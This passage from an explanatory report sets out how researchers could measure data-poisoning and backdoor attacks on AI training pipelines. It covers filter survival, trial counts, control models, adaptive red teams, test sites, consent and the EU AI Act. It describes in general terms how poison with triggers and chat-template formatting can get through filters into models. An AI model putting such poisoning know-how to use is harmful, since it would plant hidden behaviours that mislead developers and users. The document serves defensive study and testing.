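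Averaging can cause the same error within one study. If half of the poison is garbled and half is fluent, average survival is 31% and average learning is 50%, which multiply to 15.5%. The true combined average is 3.9%, because most of the text that survives is the kind the model rarely learns from.

Researchers should train on the documents that survive filtering, including any changes made to them during filtering. A rewriting step may remove the trigger but leave the harmful answer in place, and training on the original document would hide that. The number of surviving documents also varies between attempts, so each training run should use the number that survived one simulated attack instead of a fixed number.

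Learning and persistence are hard to separate. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, some backdoors were barely visible after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Researchers who assessed the two stages strictly in order would have recorded a failure to learn, then found a backdoor in the finished agent. They can either test each model in a format it already handles or measure the two stages together.

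### Choosing the application areas

Researchers can choose application areas at random or choose ones that differ as much as possible. A random sample would let them estimate the share of all areas in which an attack works. But they would need a list to sample from, and no natural list exists, because medical text could count as one area or as ten. A list of deployed systems would be easier to define, although companies would have to agree to be on it.

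If researchers choose application areas deliberately, they can use Egami and Hartman's method to draw conclusions about an untested area. The method assumes that the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. To make this plausible, researchers should include an area where they expect poison to fail, such as one with closed data and careful human labelling, and one where they expect it to work easily. They should also vary how quickly new data take effect and whether the attacker can influence the labels. Graf and colleagues suggest another contrast, between languages. An attacker may be able to supply a larger share of the online text in a language that has little of it, so a study only in English could miss the most exposed developers.

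Egami and Hartman also adapt a test for counting how many areas show an effect. Each area gives a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the poison did nothing. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply the smallest of five by 5, the next by 4, and so on. An adjusted value may never be lower than the one before it. Here is an invented example:

| p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value | Claim |
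|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 | The poison works in at least one area |
| 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | At least two |
| 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 | At least three |
| 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | At least four |
| 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | All five |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the study supports an effect in at least three of the five areas, even though four of the separate tests had p-values below it. If the poison had worked in all five, the assumption about the range would extend the conclusion to similar areas outside the study.

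The choice of data within an area matters too. Arp and colleagues trained Android malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. One detector caught 96% of the malware, but only 85% when all the apps came from Google's store. The detectors had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and a web address belonging to Google's store was among the strongest signs of a harmless app. A poisoning study built on such a dataset would measure an attack on a detector that no company would want to use.

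### Pipeline settings and controls

Within each area, the study has to vary the factors that earlier experiments found important. For a language model, these could be the strictness of the filters, whether another model rewrites the text, model size, training length, the timing of the poison and the amount of post-training. Two settings for each of these six factors give 64 combinations.

Changing one factor at a time takes far fewer runs than testing all 64 combinations, but it misses cases where two changes matter only together. A fractional factorial design, common in industrial experiments, is a compromise. Researchers run 16 of the combinations, chosen so that each factor has each setting eight times and every pair of settings occurs equally often. They can then use all 16 runs to estimate each factor's effect, although they can't separate every interaction. Filtering takes little computation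 compared with training, so it makes sense to test many kinds of poison against the filters first. Otherwise, researchers may do expensive training runs on data from which the filters have already removed all the poison.

The study also needs two sets of control models, one trained on untouched data and the other on data with harmless alterations that match the poison in number, length and style but don't teach the planted behaviour. For a text backdoor, the harmless version could contain the trigger followed by ordinary sentences. For a malware detector, the trigger could appear equally often in harmful and harmless files, so that it doesn't indicate which kind a file is.

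If a coding model writes insecure code in 2% of tests after training on untouched data, 5% after training on harmlessly altered data and 30% after training on poisoned data, then what the poison teaches accounts for 25 percentage points of the increase. The other three come from adding unusual material, and any unusual documents might have had the same effect. Researchers should also compare the models on prompts with and without the trigger. Hu and colleagues ran a useful version of this check by replacing the trigger with a neutral identifier inside the same block of text.

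### Attackers who adapt, and what they should know

A defence has to be tested against attackers who know about it and adapt. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and they cite work on evasion in which attacks designed to beat 13 existing defences got past them. But researchers have little reason to try hard to break their own defence, so a separate team should attack it, with a fixed budget and several rounds to learn from failed attempts.

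Experts disagree about how much the attackers in these tests should know. Arp and colleagues advise giving them full knowledge of the system where possible, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed practitioners, criticised poisoning research for assuming attackers with unrealistic access. Each position is right for a different kind of claim. A test of a defence should include an attacker who knows everything about the system, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret is fragile. To estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, researchers should assume the attacker knows only what an outsider could find out.

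The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how to limit what attackers know about the target pipeline. Some of their poison imitated conversations, so they formatted it with 32 public chat templates and left out the one that the finished agent would use. In a wider study, attackers could practise on public pipelines, as real ones can, but would have to finalise their poison before it entered the private pipeline under test. If they could revise it after seeing the results, the measured success rate would overstate how often attackers without that feedback would succeed.

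Tests of defences must also allow for how rare poison is. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would catch about 248 poisoned documents and discard about 10 million clean ones. In a test set that is half poison, the same filter would look almost perfect. Ignoring this difference is known as the base-rate fallacy, which Arp and colleagues warn about in security research generally.

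### How many trials are enough

If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below a limit that depends only on n:

> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

The same reasoning gives a lower limit when every trial succeeds, which is 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent trials | Upper limit if none succeeds | Lower limit if all succeed |
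|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 14 | 19% | 81% |
| 29 | 10% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

The last column can also describe application areas. If researchers draw five areas at random from a long list and the attack works in all five, they can be 95% confident only that it works in more than 55% of the areas on the list. If it works in all of 14 randomly drawn areas, the limit rises to 81%. One failure among the 14 would lower it to about 70%. These limits are slightly optimistic because they treat the result in each area as certain. They don't apply if researchers chose the areas because successful attacks had already been published there.

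For the first column, the trials must be independent. Each training run is one trial of an attack on training data, no matter how many prompts are used to test the resulting model. Three hundred failed prompts on one model show that this model rarely misbehaves, but another model trained on the same poison with a different random seed might misbehave often.

Hu and colleagues' results for the rare trigger show how much the confidence interval depends on whether the prompt or the training run is the unit of analysis. Over three training runs with about 1,000 test prompts each, the success rate averaged 10.5% and ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Treating the 3,000 prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 9.4% to 11.6%. Treating the training run as the unit gives an interval from zero to just over 31%. The standard formula is crude with only three values, but the first interval is clearly too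 narrow, because none of the three runs falls inside it.

The error in an average over R training runs with n prompts each has two parts:

> variance of the average = (variance between runs) / R + (variance between prompts) / (R × n)

Testing more prompts reduces the error from sampling prompts but not the error from variation between training runs. With the spread that Hu and colleagues observed, ten times as many prompts would leave the standard error at about 4.9 percentage points, while spreading the original 3,000 prompts over 12 training runs would cut it to about 2.5. Models that share an early training stage count as one trial of an attack on that stage, so ten fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model are one trial of an attack on pretraining.

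Measuring the whole chain directly is usually impractical. The garbled text in the invented example succeeds in 0.36% of attacks, so researchers would need about 830 complete attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. They can instead measure each stage on many items that passed the previous one and multiply the estimates, but the errors compound. If each of five estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the product could typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the study should report a range.

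### Where researchers could run the study

No single place allows a test of all five stages.

| Place | Stages it can test | Main weakness | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pipeline | Survival, learning, persistence | May differ from commercial practice | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Sealed copy of a production pipeline | Survival, learning, persistence, and activation in simulated use | Depends on the company's cooperation | The company and outside testers |
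| Harmless markers on the live web | Access, survival | Can't show whether a harmful behaviour would take hold | Researchers with the consent of site owners |

The developers of Olmo publish their data, code and intermediate models, so other groups can check every step. Hu and colleagues modelled their training stages on the Olmo 3 recipe. Attackers can study the published filters too, so an open pipeline may be easier to attack than a private one with the same filters.

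Cost limits the size of the models. Graf and colleagues trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours on four nodes of Nvidia H100 processors. Assuming eight processors per node and $3 per processor-hour, a run costs a little under $900. Three runs of each of the 16 pipeline combinations would cost about $41,000. Computation grows roughly with the square of model size when the amount of text per parameter stays the same, so one run with 70 billion parameters would cost about $2.5 million, and all 48 about $120 million. A sensible plan would use many small runs to measure the effects and a few large ones to check whether the pattern continues.

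A company could run its private filters and training code on an isolated copy of its data that an outside team has poisoned, then delete the resulting models. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs. This test would go further, because outsiders would choose the poison and nothing from the test would reach a product. The staff who maintain the filters shouldn't know what the poison looks like. The company and the testers should agree in advance to publish the result whatever it is, since otherwise only reassuring results may appear. Using a smaller model would reduce the cost but leave open whether a full-size model behaves the same way.

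To measure how much poison survives filtering, researchers can publish marker documents containing harmless invented facts, such as the founding year of a town that doesn't exist, and look for them in later training sets. The markers should resemble the poison they stand in for, because whether a document passes a filter depends on its form. Random strings would be easy to trace, but their survival rate wouldn't measure how much poison survives.

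Researchers can search an open dataset for the markers, but with a closed model they have to ask questions. They could write 2,000 invented facts as markers, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If the model, with web search off, later answers 30% of four-choice questions about the published facts correctly and 25% of those about the private ones, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. That would be good evidence that some markers entered the training data. Finding no gap would prove little, because a model may be trained on a fact once without retaining it.

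Researchers would have to put the same poison, or a harmless substitute, through all three places to connect the stages. The substitute is the least reliable part of this test, because a harmless fact may be easier to place and harder to learn than a malicious instruction. Researchers could check this by training on both in the open pipeline.

### Consent, disclosure and access

Even harmless comments are spam if the site owner hasn't agreed to them. To test moderation fairly, a study could recruit owners who consent to the comments but don't tell their moderators when to expect them. Invented facts can still mislead readers or spread to other sites, so each page should carry a visible notice. A public register should also list all the markers once the study ends. The notice might affect whether a filter keeps the page, and the researchers could measure that effect on an open pipeline.

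Models with working backdoors need stricter handling because someone could download one without knowing what it is and build a product on it. Researchers should keep such models offline or delete them, and publish success rates and measurement methods before they publish working poison. If a test reveals a weakness in a company's pipeline, the company needs time to fix it, but a fixed publication deadline would stop the company from delaying indefinitely.

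Access is the hardest problem. Academic groups can run open pipelines at small scale and place markers, but only developers can test their own filters and full training runs. A hospital or bank may be unable to share its data, so its own staff would have to run the test under an outsider's protocol. Companies with the best defences are likely to be the ones that volunteer, which would make the average result too reassuring.

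### What standards and law require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US guide to the terminology of attacks on AI requires a study like this. The US guide, written by Vassilev and colleagues and published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues write that a general lack of reliable benchmarks makes results from different papers "routinely incomparable". They ask researchers to test defences adversarially and to judge them on robustness, accuracy and other qualities together, because improving one may worsen another. They deliberately don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, so an organisation that follows the guide still has to decide whether a 1% attack success rate is low enough.

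Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya names data poisoning and calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks "where appropriate". It doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or a number of trials for testing them. The Article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include a shared protocol for poisoning tests.

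Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. That figure would be little help in detecting a backdoor, because a poisoned model can be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models.

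These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them in 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The new dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, depend on the kind of system:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Employment, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
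| Systems in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from the National Law Review. Face recognition for the police and AI in a medical device could fall under these rules, but most spam filters, video recommenders and coding assistants probably don't. Testing those systems across application areas would depend on whether developers are willing, their customers demand it or other laws require it.
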